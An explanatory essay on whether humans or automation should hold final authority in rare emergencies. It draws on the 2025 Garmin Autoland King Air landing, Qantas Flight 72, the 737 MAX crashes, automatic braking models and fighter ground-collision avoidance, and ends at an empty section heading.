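# Human or automated judgement in rare emergencies, and why the answer often comes only afterwards

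## What it means to be in charge in a rare emergency

Aircraft, power stations, cars, hospital equipment and military warning systems all combine automatic control with human supervision. Most of the time the person and the automation would take the same action, or the difference does little harm. A rare emergency is a dangerous event so infrequent that few or no records exist of how anyone has handled one like it. In such an event, the person and the automation may choose different actions with no time to work out which is right, so one must have final authority, meaning that its choice overrides the other's. Psychologists and engineers have argued since the 1950s about how to divide work between people and machines. They have the least evidence about who should have final authority in a rare emergency, because such events hardly ever happen.

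### The flight of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. About 36 minutes later it landed near Denver without either pilot flying the approach. Autoland, an emergency system made by the avionics company Garmin, had chosen the airport, flown there, touched down and braked to a stop. Garmin confirmed in a statement carried in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* that this was the first time the system had handled a real emergency from start to finish.

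According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the aircraft rapidly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet during the climb, and both pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft also had Emergency Descent Mode, a companion function to Autoland that starts an automatic descent when cabin pressure falls abnormally low. According to the *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice to pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Autoland checks whether a pilot responds after the descent and activates if it detects no input. It can also activate after erratic flying, again if no pilot responds, or when anyone aboard presses a button.

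The operator said both functions engaged automatically, as designed, once the cabin altitude passed the set limit. It did not say what the pilots did when the system checked for a response, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, examined the flight. If the FAA's description applies to this aircraft, the software cannot distinguish a conscious crew that does not respond from an unconscious one.

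Autoland then used a synthetic voice to transmit the aircraft's call sign, report "pilot incapacitation" and announce an emergency landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 Right at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport. The wording follows a fixed script, and the pilots were in fact conscious and at their stations.

The crew could have cancelled Autoland at any point. The operator said they left it engaged because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". That last reason also affected their use of the radio. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice on the radio said that switching would mean cancelling Autoland. *King Air autolands in Colorado*, published by the US aircraft owners' and pilots'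 association AOPA, found no human voice from the aircraft on the airport tower's frequency. The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, kept other traffic away and cleared it to land on any runway. It landed safely, nobody needed medical treatment, and the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day.

AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* carried statements from both US authorities in December 2025. The FAA was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, was gathering information to see whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither appears to have published a finding since. *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), a review of the system published six months later by the trade publication Aviation International News,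 says Garmin is "learning from this event" but reports no findings from either agency. Almost everything known about the crew's reasons therefore comes from their employer.

### What Autoland had to beat

Garmin designed Autoland with a different flight in mind, a Learjet 35 that crashed near Aberdeen, South Dakota, on 25 October 1999, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and the five other people aboard. The pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours. Air Force pilots who intercepted the jet saw what appeared to be frost on its windshields. The NTSB concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the crew, but could not determine why they had not received the oxygen they needed. AIN (2025), reporting on a later fatal crash that the NTSB also attributed to lost cabin pressure, cited FAA guidance that pilots may have only 30 to 120 seconds of useful consciousness in the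 thin air between 30,000 and 35,000 feet.

Garmin's safety case, the argument it made to regulators that the system was safe enough to certify, assumed a crew that could do nothing. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that this situation is "post-catastrophic" and that a flight's chances are "really quite low" once it has lost its crew, though in 2024 a passenger landed another King Air after the pilot's cardiac arrest (AIN, *NTSB: Passenger Safely Lands King Air C90A*, 2026). But a system that lands the aircraft most of the time is a great improvement on hoping that a passenger can.

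That assumption made a cheaper system possible. Airliners' automatic landing systems, which work in extremely low visibility, need double or triple redundancy in their autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, as well as suitable ground installations at airports. Garmin argued that equipment used only in emergencies should not have to meet all the airliner requirements, including the target of no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. The FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed, though neither Straub nor the FAA would say which requirements the regulators had relaxed. The first certification came in May 2020, on the Piper M600, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had the system, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026).

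To get Autoland certified, the safety case had to show that an emergency flight with an incapacitated crew was far more likely to end safely with the system than without it. The two pilots over Colorado were conscious and on oxygen, so their choice depended on whether Autoland was more likely than they were to land the aircraft safely, which certification did not require anyone to show.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* is 5 per cent and *A* is 95 per cent. Autoland then saves 90 more of every 100 flights whose crews are unconscious. When it replaces a working crew, the result depends on *C*. If *C* is 99 per cent, Autoland loses four more flights in every 100 than the crew would. If cloud, ice and mountains lower *C* to 85 per cent, it saves ten more. The pilots had to guess whether Autoland was safer than flying the aircraft themselves.

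The gap between *I* and *C* also explains omissions that would otherwise look alarming. Autoland does not see and avoid other aircraft, according to the FAA notice, and has no link to the collision-avoidance system. It does not check for closed runways, detect vehicles on them or follow controllers' instructions. If it loses satellite positioning, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. It also cannot go around (abandon a bad approach and try again). Two working pilots could have done most of these things, but an unconscious crew would have done none of them, so the omissions are no disadvantage when Autoland is compared with *I*.

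The flight manual gave the crew little help in weighing this. The Air Current found that the manual's supplement on Autoland describes the system only at a high level and does not mention that Autoland cannot go around. The supplement also limits use to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation", though the FAA said that partially incapacitated pilots may switch the system on. For a fully fit crew, the operator relied on the pilot's legal authority to depart from any rule in an emergency. The Air Current reported that Garmin had given less thought to what such a crew might need, such as control of the radio. Straub said the design did not rule out a functioning crew but had to work even if the crew was helpless.

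### Authority, missed emergencies and false activations

Autoland flew the plane over Colorado, but the pilots kept final authority. The system overrode them when it took the controls (an override is an action by one party that cancels or replaces the other's). They could have overridden it in turn, and their employer says they were ready to, but they decided to leave it alone. A passenger who cannot fly has the same authority but not the skill to use it, and Garmin designed the touchscreen to keep passengers' hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

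Whoever is in charge, whether a person or a system, can fail to act in a real emergency (a missed emergency), as on the Learjet, or take emergency action when there is no emergency (a false activation). The King Air flight is hard to classify. Autoland activated correctly if the emergency was the loss of pressure, but the activation was false if the emergency was the incapacitation that the synthetic voice announced, because the pilots were fine. Designers can usually reduce one kind of failure only by accepting more of the other. A system that waits longer for a pilot's reply will take over from fewer healthy crews but leave an unconscious crew without help for longer.

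Reliability in emergencies is the chance of handling an emergency well, given that one has occurred. It can differ sharply from average reliability because nearly all flights are routine. Imagine a human controller and an automated one, each responsible for a million flights, of which ten become emergencies. One of them, and it could be either, fails on 100 routine flights and in five of the emergencies. The other fails on 1,000 routine flights and in one emergency. The second controller fails more than nine times as often overall, with 1,001 failures against 105, but the first is five times as likely to fail in an emergency.

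### Degrees of automation

Control seldom belongs wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. Engineers describe the range between with levels of automation, a scale that goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978–79. The version in Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, has eight steps:

1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
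2. The computer suggests several ways to do the task.
3. The computer picks one way.
4. It carries out its choice if the person approves.
5. It carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
6. It acts, then informs the person.
7. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
8. It chooses and acts, and ignores the person.

One system can operate at several of these levels during a single flight. While Autoland waits for a pilot's response, it is close to level 5. Once it takes over, it acts and reports what it is doing, which is level 6, although a pilot can still cancel it. If the crew is unconscious, it is in effect at level 8, because nobody can object.

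Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 accidents in aviation and other fields and concluded that no level of automation guarantees safety. They recommended moving back towards manual control in abnormal situations that the higher levels cannot handle, which assumes that someone can recognise such a situation in time. Some of the accidents happened because crews switched automation off in an emergency and their manual recovery was wrong or too slow, and others because crews left it on when it could not cope.

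An older approach asks which tasks suit people and which suit machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce the original, which in shortened form runs as follows:

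| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
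| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues wrote only about "present-day machines" and rightly warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. By 2006 Sheridan and Nadler thought that machines had made considerable progress in detection, pattern recognition and the storage and retrieval of information, but that inductive reasoning and judgement "remain elusive". That assessment is now twenty years old and is also out of date.

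Even taken at face value, the list does not settle who should handle a rare emergency, because such an event calls for abilities from both columns. Flying an approach through cloud while managing speed, flaps and radio calls takes quick responses and the ability to do many things at once. Noticing a truck on the runway and abandoning the landing takes judgement and improvisation. De Winter and Dodou recount a deeper objection from the human factors researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who argued that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses, because giving a task to a computer changes what the remaining people are good at. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory of what gets automated, because it makes little sense to automate a task the machine does worse. They also quote the engineer William Rouse, who asked why a task should belong strictly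 to one performer when either could sometimes do it acceptably.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about flights like this one tend to confuse three questions: whether human or automated judgement is better on average, which is better in this kind of emergency, and which turned out to be right this time.

Average performance is little help in deciding whether a human or an automated system should be in charge in a rare emergency. The flight manual prohibits using Autoland in normal operations, so it has no routine record to compare with that of human pilots. Other automated systems have long routine records, but mostly from days when nothing went wrong.

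To judge whether pilots or Autoland would do better in an emergency like this, someone first has to say what kind of emergency it was. If it was a flight with no pilot able to fly, Autoland is clearly better. If it was a loss of pressure in icy cloud over mountains, with two pilots awake and on oxygen, neither has a meaningful track record. Ten months after the flight, Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one recorded real-world activation.

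Daleo wrote that the system passed its test "with flying colors", and AIN noted that many people saw the landing as field validation. The landing showed that the equipment can complete the whole sequence outside a test or demonstration, but not that leaving Autoland engaged was the better choice, because two trained pilots on oxygen might well have landed safely too. Some commentators praised the crew for trusting the system and others condemned them for it. The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone badly.

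There are three main positions on who should have final authority. The first gives it to the people on the spot, because they may notice things the designers did not foresee and improvise a response. The second lets automation act alone in defined emergencies, because people may be too slow, too confused or unconscious. The third, situation-adaptive authority, shifts final authority between person and automation as circumstances change, so that whichever is better placed to act has it.

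## The case for giving people the last word

The fullest defence of human final authority comes from Charles Billings, a specialist in aerospace medicine at NASA. Billings wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) after ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners, during which US accident rates had held level or fallen. He accepted that human error was the main cause of accidents, but he worried about a run of accidents in which crews and automation had worked badly together. He proposed human-centred automation, which helps pilots while leaving them in command.

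Billings argued that because pilots are responsible for the safety of a flight, they must command everything that affects it. In a 1997 talk, reposted as *Issues Concerning Human Centered* (2017), he added that command includes "the means to intervene constructively". For Billings, this required more than an off switch. Pilots must be involved in a flight to command it, and they need information to stay involved. They must also be able to predict the automation's behaviour in order to monitor it. Because people fail too, the automation should also monitor the pilots, and each needs information about the other's goals.

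David Woods reached the same principle by studying how people and machines coordinate. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, quotes them both as saying that "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation".

### The argument from the unforeseen

Apart from responsibility, the case rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers cannot foresee every event.
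2. Automation can deal only with what its designers foresaw.
3. People can improvise a response to at least some of the rest.
4. So people should be able to overrule the automation.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that people can adapt to emergencies that designers did not anticipate. Billings pointed to an engine that broke apart on a DC-10 near Sioux City in 1989, a cargo door that failed on a Boeing 747 the same year, and a Boeing 737 that lost part of its fuselage over Hawaii. The Sioux City crew lost all hydraulic power to their flight controls and steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached a runway, and although the aircraft broke up on landing, most of the people aboard survived. Inagaki, who goes on to criticise the principle of human final authority, gives the same reason for keeping human supervisors, saying that operators finish the designers'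 work when they adapt a system to such situations.

For the second premise, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) returns to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about "literal-minded" machines. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the real one, so it may take an action that would be correct if the model were true but is disastrous in reality. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods calls the resulting weakness brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance when events go beyond a system's limits.

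The premise is easy to overstate, though. An automatic response can suit an unplanned event if that event calls for the same action as a planned one. Over Colorado, Autoland followed its programming literally and announced that two healthy pilots were incapacitated, but it still landed the aircraft safely.

On the third premise, Billings credited people with the ability to pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and form abstract ideas. He thought computers could not match the resulting flexibility and perhaps never would. That forecast now looks wrong, since AI systems work through unfamiliar problems in many fields, but much cockpit equipment still lacks this flexibility. Autoland, for example, is deterministic according to The Air Current, meaning it does the same thing each time in the same conditions. That allowed regulators to test it.

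Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, offer the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of improvisation. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off mains and battery power to several reactors. The operators could no longer monitor or control the main cooling functions, and their written procedures did not apply, so they used car batteries to power sensors and controllers. This was useful and no designer had planned it, but three reactors still melted down. Defenders of human authority also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, and the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009.

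Billings therefore preferred soft limits in fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Soft limits warn or resist the pilot but can be overridden. Some fly-by-wire aircraft instead have hard limits, which keep bank and pitch within set angles however far the pilot moves the stick. Billings cited a wide-body crew who had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several crews whose manoeuvres exceeded their aircraft's legal load limit. Nearly all of the overloaded aircraft returned, though damaged, and Billings argued that hard limits would have prevented those manoeuvres.

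### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet, with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It carried three units that measured its speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. One of the three units began sending brief, false values, or spikes, for everything it measured. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over by hand.

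Two minutes after the spikes began, the flight control computers pushed the nose down sharply, as they would to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not at risk of stalling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), recorded injuries to at least 110 passengers and nine of the crew, 12 of them serious. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and the ATSB found that they suffered more and worse injuries than those who were strapped in.

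Airbus's designers had foreseen false readings, but their safeguard had a flaw that only a particular timing of errors would expose. The computers compared the three units, and when one value jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present when that interval ended, the computers accepted it as genuine. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million hours of flying by A330s and the related A340s.

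The crew could do little about the first dive. The captain was already flying manually, so there was no autopilot to disconnect. The stall protection had commanded the dive, and in the A330's normal control mode it overrides the pilot's sidestick. He pulled back on the stick and later told investigators that the aircraft did not respond at first. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again. The crew had no procedure for removing the faulty unit's air data from the computers' calculations. But they were able to level the aircraft, declare an emergency and divert to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, where they landed about an hour after the fault began.

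For someone who shares Billings's view, this incident shows the harm a hard limit can do. The person at the controls knew that the aircraft was not stalling, but the computers responded as if it were and briefly overrode the pilot. A defender of hard limits can answer that the same protection stops real stalls when a confused crew pulls back too far, and that a single false dive in 28 million hours may be acceptable in return. Nobody can settle that without knowing how many stalls the protection has prevented.

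On 27 December 2008 the same kind of unit failed on another Qantas A330, flying from Perth to Singapore. Airbus had by then issued a procedure for the fault. The crew switched the unit off and returned to Perth, and the nose never dropped. Human intervention worked well, but only because engineers had learned from the first accident what the crew should do.

### When the crew did not foresee it either

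That sequel shows the weakness in the third premise. An event that surprises the designers is likely to surprise the operators too, and they have less time to think about it. Feary and Roth describe a Boeing 737 that crashed on approach to Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. The crew knew that the captain's radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. They did not realise that its false readings were also reaching the automatic throttle, which cut the thrust. The aircraft stalled and the crew failed to recover it. They had full authority to push the throttles forward, but they understood the problem too late. Boeing also knew of the sensor fault and had advised against using the affected automatic throttle for landing, but did not consider the fault a safety hazard.

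Woods's 2025 presentation summarises a wider study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents to see how automation had helped or hindered. They found that automated systems could block or overrule a crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation, and that cues were often too ambiguous for the crew to tell what had gone wrong. Alerts could bury important information, and misbehaving automation could speed events up just when the crew needed time. They also found that crews played a central part in resolving the trouble, usually by changing which automatic systems were in use. The study covers only 18 events, which the researchers selected, so it can show how crews succeed and fail but not how often.

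Defenders reply that crews misread automation because designers made it hard to read. Billings demanded predictable, informative automation as well as human command, so they argue that the Amsterdam crash was a breach of his principles and cannot count against them. This is partly fair, but it makes the doctrine hard to test, since its supporters can blame almost any failed human recovery on poor design. It also offers little help to crews who have to fly existing aircraft, and whose skill and attention may have faded after years of watching automation work.

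They can also argue that a person with authority may fail, whereas a person without it cannot help at all. This overlooks the flights on which the automation is right and the person overrules it. Let *q* be the share of emergencies in which the automation would act wrongly, *r* the chance that a person then steps in successfully, and *w* the chance that a person wrecks a correct automatic response by overriding it. Giving people the last word saves more flights than it costs only if

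*q* × *r* > (1 − *q*) × *w*

As a made-up example, if the automation is wrong in 10 of every 100 emergencies and people rescue 40 per cent of those flights, their override saves 4 flights. If they also lose 5 per cent of the other 90 flights by overriding automation that was right, the override loses 4.5 flights, more than it saves. If they lose only 2 per cent, it loses 1.8 and is well worth having. Nobody has good figures for these rates in a rare emergency.

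Billings knew that *w* was not zero. Early ground proximity warning systems, which alert a crew to rising terrain, gave so many false alarms that some crews disbelieved genuine ones, with what he called "tragic results". He concluded that warnings should be more dependable, but he still opposed automation that could act without the pilot. He held that the absence of failures and inadequacies in such automation "must be proven conclusively by automation designers" before aviation considered any other approach.

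### One pilot in the cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recently applied a similar burden of proof to a proposal to remove people from the cockpit. Airliners now fly with at least two pilots. EASA studied extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise so that the other can rest on long flights, and single-pilot operations, in which one pilot flies the whole way. Either would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

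The Dutch and German aerospace research centres carried out the work, and Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks of extended minimum-crew and single-pilot operations in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the conclusion that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpits. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots among the dangers that could not be adequately reduced.

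EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, January 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, before the agency reconsiders, it wants cockpits that have autonomous safety backups and can manage workload, track the pilot's health and recognise security threats.

Pilots' unions welcomed the outcome, but it only partly supports the case for human authority. The researchers found that nobody could show one pilot would be as safe as two, which is a weaker finding than that one pilot would be less safe. They also compared two people with one, and most of the dangers AFM lists are human weaknesses that a second human covers. A backup for a lone pilot who has fallen asleep must be able to act without that pilot's consent. EASA's conditions for reopening the question therefore point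 towards automation with more authority.

### Someone has to answer for it

The argument from accountability is that pilots must be able to control a flight because it would be unfair to make them answer for one they could not control. It does not depend on people being better at emergencies. In US law the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. The pilot may also set rules aside in an emergency, a power the King Air's operator relied on. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's point that the pilot keeps this legal responsibility however much automation is in use, even when on the ground. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation certification, told The Air Current that performing a task differs from being accountable for it, and that accountability "can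 only reside with a human actor", or with an organisation made up of people.

One difficulty is that Dietrich's definition includes organisations. If a manufacturer can answer for what its software does, accountability requires a person or company to stand behind the decision, but not necessarily the pilot. Parts of aviation already work this way. Computers on modern engines control fuel flow and power without the crew's approval, and The Air Current counts them among the industry's successes. Billings was warier, and objected to engine controllers that cut an overspeeding engine back to idle even if no other engine was running, because a crew with one engine left might prefer a damaged engine to none.

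The emergency rule also covers less than it may seem to. It excuses a pilot who breaks a regulation, but it doesn't give the pilot control over the aircraft's computers. The captain of Flight 72 could lawfully have ignored any regulation, but he still had no way to cancel the first nose-down command.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how wide the gap can be between having the last word in law, as both captains did, and being able to control the aircraft. A system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Mumaw, a human factors researcher, and a co-author trace both accidents to the crews' inability to overcome it. The first crew did not know that the system existed. The second followed the new advice to cut its electrical power, but could not turn the manual control wheel against the force of the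 air. They restored the power, and the system pushed the nose down again.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a human operator with little real control can take the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. If final authority works this way in practice, the accountability argument works against the people it was supposed to protect. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, similarly complains that autonomy creates gaps between responsibility and authority.

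A defender of human authority can accept all of this and reply that the MAX crews never had authority in Billings's sense, because they lacked the means to intervene constructively. The remedy would be to give pilots those means or stop holding them responsible. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, asks what information and capability a person needs before anyone can hold that person accountable for the aircraft, its vice president Brandon Suarez told The Air Current.

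A person with the last word needs time to use it. Inagaki describes an Airbus A330 test flight at Toulouse in 1994, on which the crew engaged the autopilot six seconds after take-off and simulated an engine failure two seconds later. The autopilot had calculated its climb for two engines, at 6,000 feet a minute. With one engine idling, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to meet its target. The pilots saw that something was wrong but could not tell what the autopilot was doing or why. The captain had the authority to disconnect it and did so, but by then the nose was more than 31 degrees up and it was too late to recover.

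Better displays might have saved that crew a few seconds. Billings made an exception for faster emergencies, writing that automation must do tasks that are "so time-critical that humans may be unable to perform them effectively". He did not say how many emergencies this exception covers, or whether the pilot should still be able to cancel the automation once it has begun to act.

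## The case for letting automation act alone

The opposing case starts from Billings's exception for emergencies too fast for people to handle. Some emergencies are over before anyone can understand them, and a warning helps only if someone notices it, believes it and responds correctly in time. Supporters of automatic action argue that a system that can detect such a danger and has a correct response ready should act without waiting for a person.

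The time to respond to a warning can range from a few seconds to about half a minute. According to Inagaki, an airliner's ground proximity system gives its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. The system that prevents mid-air collisions advises the crew to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and pilots are supposed to respond within five seconds. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before the crash, and most drivers have no regular emergency training. Both airliner systems leave the flying to the crew. Inagaki thinks automation could go further and act without an order, provided the operator had approved such life-saving actions beforehand. A person would still make the decision, but before knowing what the emergency was.

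### Braking for a distracted driver

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability theory to compare warnings with automatic action. In one of their two examples, the car ahead slows sharply and a distracted driver behind it does nothing. A computer monitors the traffic. If it detects danger, it checks whether the driver is braking, and if not, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself. The comparison needs three probabilities:

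- *d* is the chance that the computer detects the danger, given that the danger is real.
- *n* is the chance that it correctly registers that the driver has not braked.
- *h* is the chance that the driver heeds a warning and brakes in time.

The model assumes that the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, so the probabilities multiply. A warning also needs a response from the driver, which adds a third factor:

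chance that a warning prevents the crash = *d* × *n* × *h*

chance that automatic braking prevents the crash = *d* × *n*

Since *h* cannot be more than 1, the warning can never do better than the brakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 0.98, *n* is 0.99 and *h* is 0.7. The probability of preventing the crash is then 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.68, with the warning and 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97, with automatic braking. In every 100 such situations, the brakes prevent about 29 more crashes. If drivers heeded warnings more reliably and *h* rose to 0.95, the difference would shrink to about five crashes. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of the brakes, because it counts every correct activation as a crash prevented, and on an icy road some cars would still hit the one in front.

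The computer can also report a danger that does not exist, with probability *f*. When the road is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, the chance of a false activation is *f* × *n*, whether the computer warns or brakes. An unneeded warning is a nuisance, but unneeded emergency braking can get the car hit from behind. Safe moments also vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small *f* can produce more false activations than real ones. Automatic braking prevents more of the crashes in the model than warnings do, but whether it does more good overall depends on how often it brakes unnecessarily and how much harm that does.

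Less obviously, false warnings lower *h*, because drivers who stop trusting them stop heeding them. Designers can reduce *f* by letting the computer gather more information before it decides. But Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond, so this also lowers *h*. Automatic brakes lose much less by waiting, as long as enough time remains to stop the car. Designers of emergency systems have made use of this advantage.

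### Blocking what a driver wants to do

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other example, the computer infers from more frequent glances at the side mirror that the driver intends to change lanes, and it detects a faster car coming up from behind in the next lane. It can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder to change lanes (soft protection), or briefly ignore the driver's steering (hard protection). The two kinds of protection resemble the soft and hard limits that Billings compared in aircraft.

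Hard protection prevents a collision whenever the computer has correctly identified both the driver's intention and the danger. A warning or a stiff wheel works only if the driver also gives up the manoeuvre, so hard protection prevents the most collisions. All three are equally likely to be triggered by mistake. A driver can ignore a false warning or push through a stiff wheel, but hard protection blocks a lane change that was safe, and perhaps necessary if the driver was swerving around something.

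Mistakes are also more likely here than with braking. A car's electronics can easily detect whether the driver's foot is on the brake, but they must infer an intention early, from indirect signs. Drivers differ in skill and in the risks they accept, so no single threshold for danger will suit them all.

Inagaki and Sheridan summarise simulator experiments that Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai published in 2007 and 2008. When drivers disregarded warnings, automatic action prevented more accidents than the warnings did, both by braking and, in lane-change situations, by blocking the steering. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept having their steering blocked. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them doing what they want.

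The drivers' resistance is more striking because the simulated computer never made a mistake, so they had no false activations to complain about. But the harm from false activations is also what makes the choice difficult, so the experiments support the safety case for letting automation act alone only when it never activates falsely.

The law was another obstacle. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". They argue that if this means the person must always be in control, a car is not allowed to brake by itself even to prevent a crash. They preferred to let the car act automatically but give the driver a way to take back authority, as soft protection does.

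### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. US Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attribute 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes, and it entered service in late 2014. It uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it.

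One of the pilots it saved was a student in an F-16 with the Arizona Air National Guard, who passed out during a high-speed turn in a practice dogfight. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the student remembers "just waking up and hearing 'recover.'" The aircraft was already righting itself by then, and the student added to the pull. Such blackouts last 12 seconds on average, and the pilot takes another 15 seconds to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). While a pilot is unconscious, *h* is zero and no warning can help.

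The ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli business. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reported this latest count on 2 December 2026, after he gave it at a conference. In 2022, the US Air Force had already credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, so either it has saved no more F-16s since then or the figure is out of date.

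Even these counts involve judgement, because counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the three F-22 cases. In June 2020 a disoriented pilot in cloud over Alaska rolled to 135 degrees, past the vertical, and dived at about 600 miles an hour. The system took over and finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. In 2021 another pilot, searching for an opponent in a practice fight, dived towards the Pacific until the system pulled the aircraft out. But in 2016, over the Gulf of Mexico, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot made the recovery.

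The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves. Lockheed Martin counted only the one over Alaska, citing an analysis by a Defense Department safety office. The F-22's simpler version of the system uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following the terrain, which the Safety Center said leaves more room for interpretation. If the 2016 case was a save, it came from a warning, so it belongs on the other side of Inagaki and Sheridan's comparison.

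The tallies also leave out false activations, so they aren't enough to judge the system as a whole. Its designers tried to keep false activations rare, and a summary of the requirements from the US Air Force's Air Combat Command specifies that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. It waits until the last moment, when a warning would be useless, so a conscious pilot has every chance to pull up first. Pilots resisted the system at first, but Skoog, one of its testers, says in Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* that opinion reversed completely within weeks of its introduction. This fits the simulator results, since the system does something the pilot has failed to do and almost always wants done.

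The US Navy kept a system in its Super Hornet fighters that warns the pilot of terrain and shows how to avoid it, but does not take control. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy wrote that an automatic system "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades". It now plans to install one, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. The Navy made that claim while asking for money, but its reasoning is plausible, because the existing warnings could not help a pilot who was unable to respond.

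### Emergencies that people made worse

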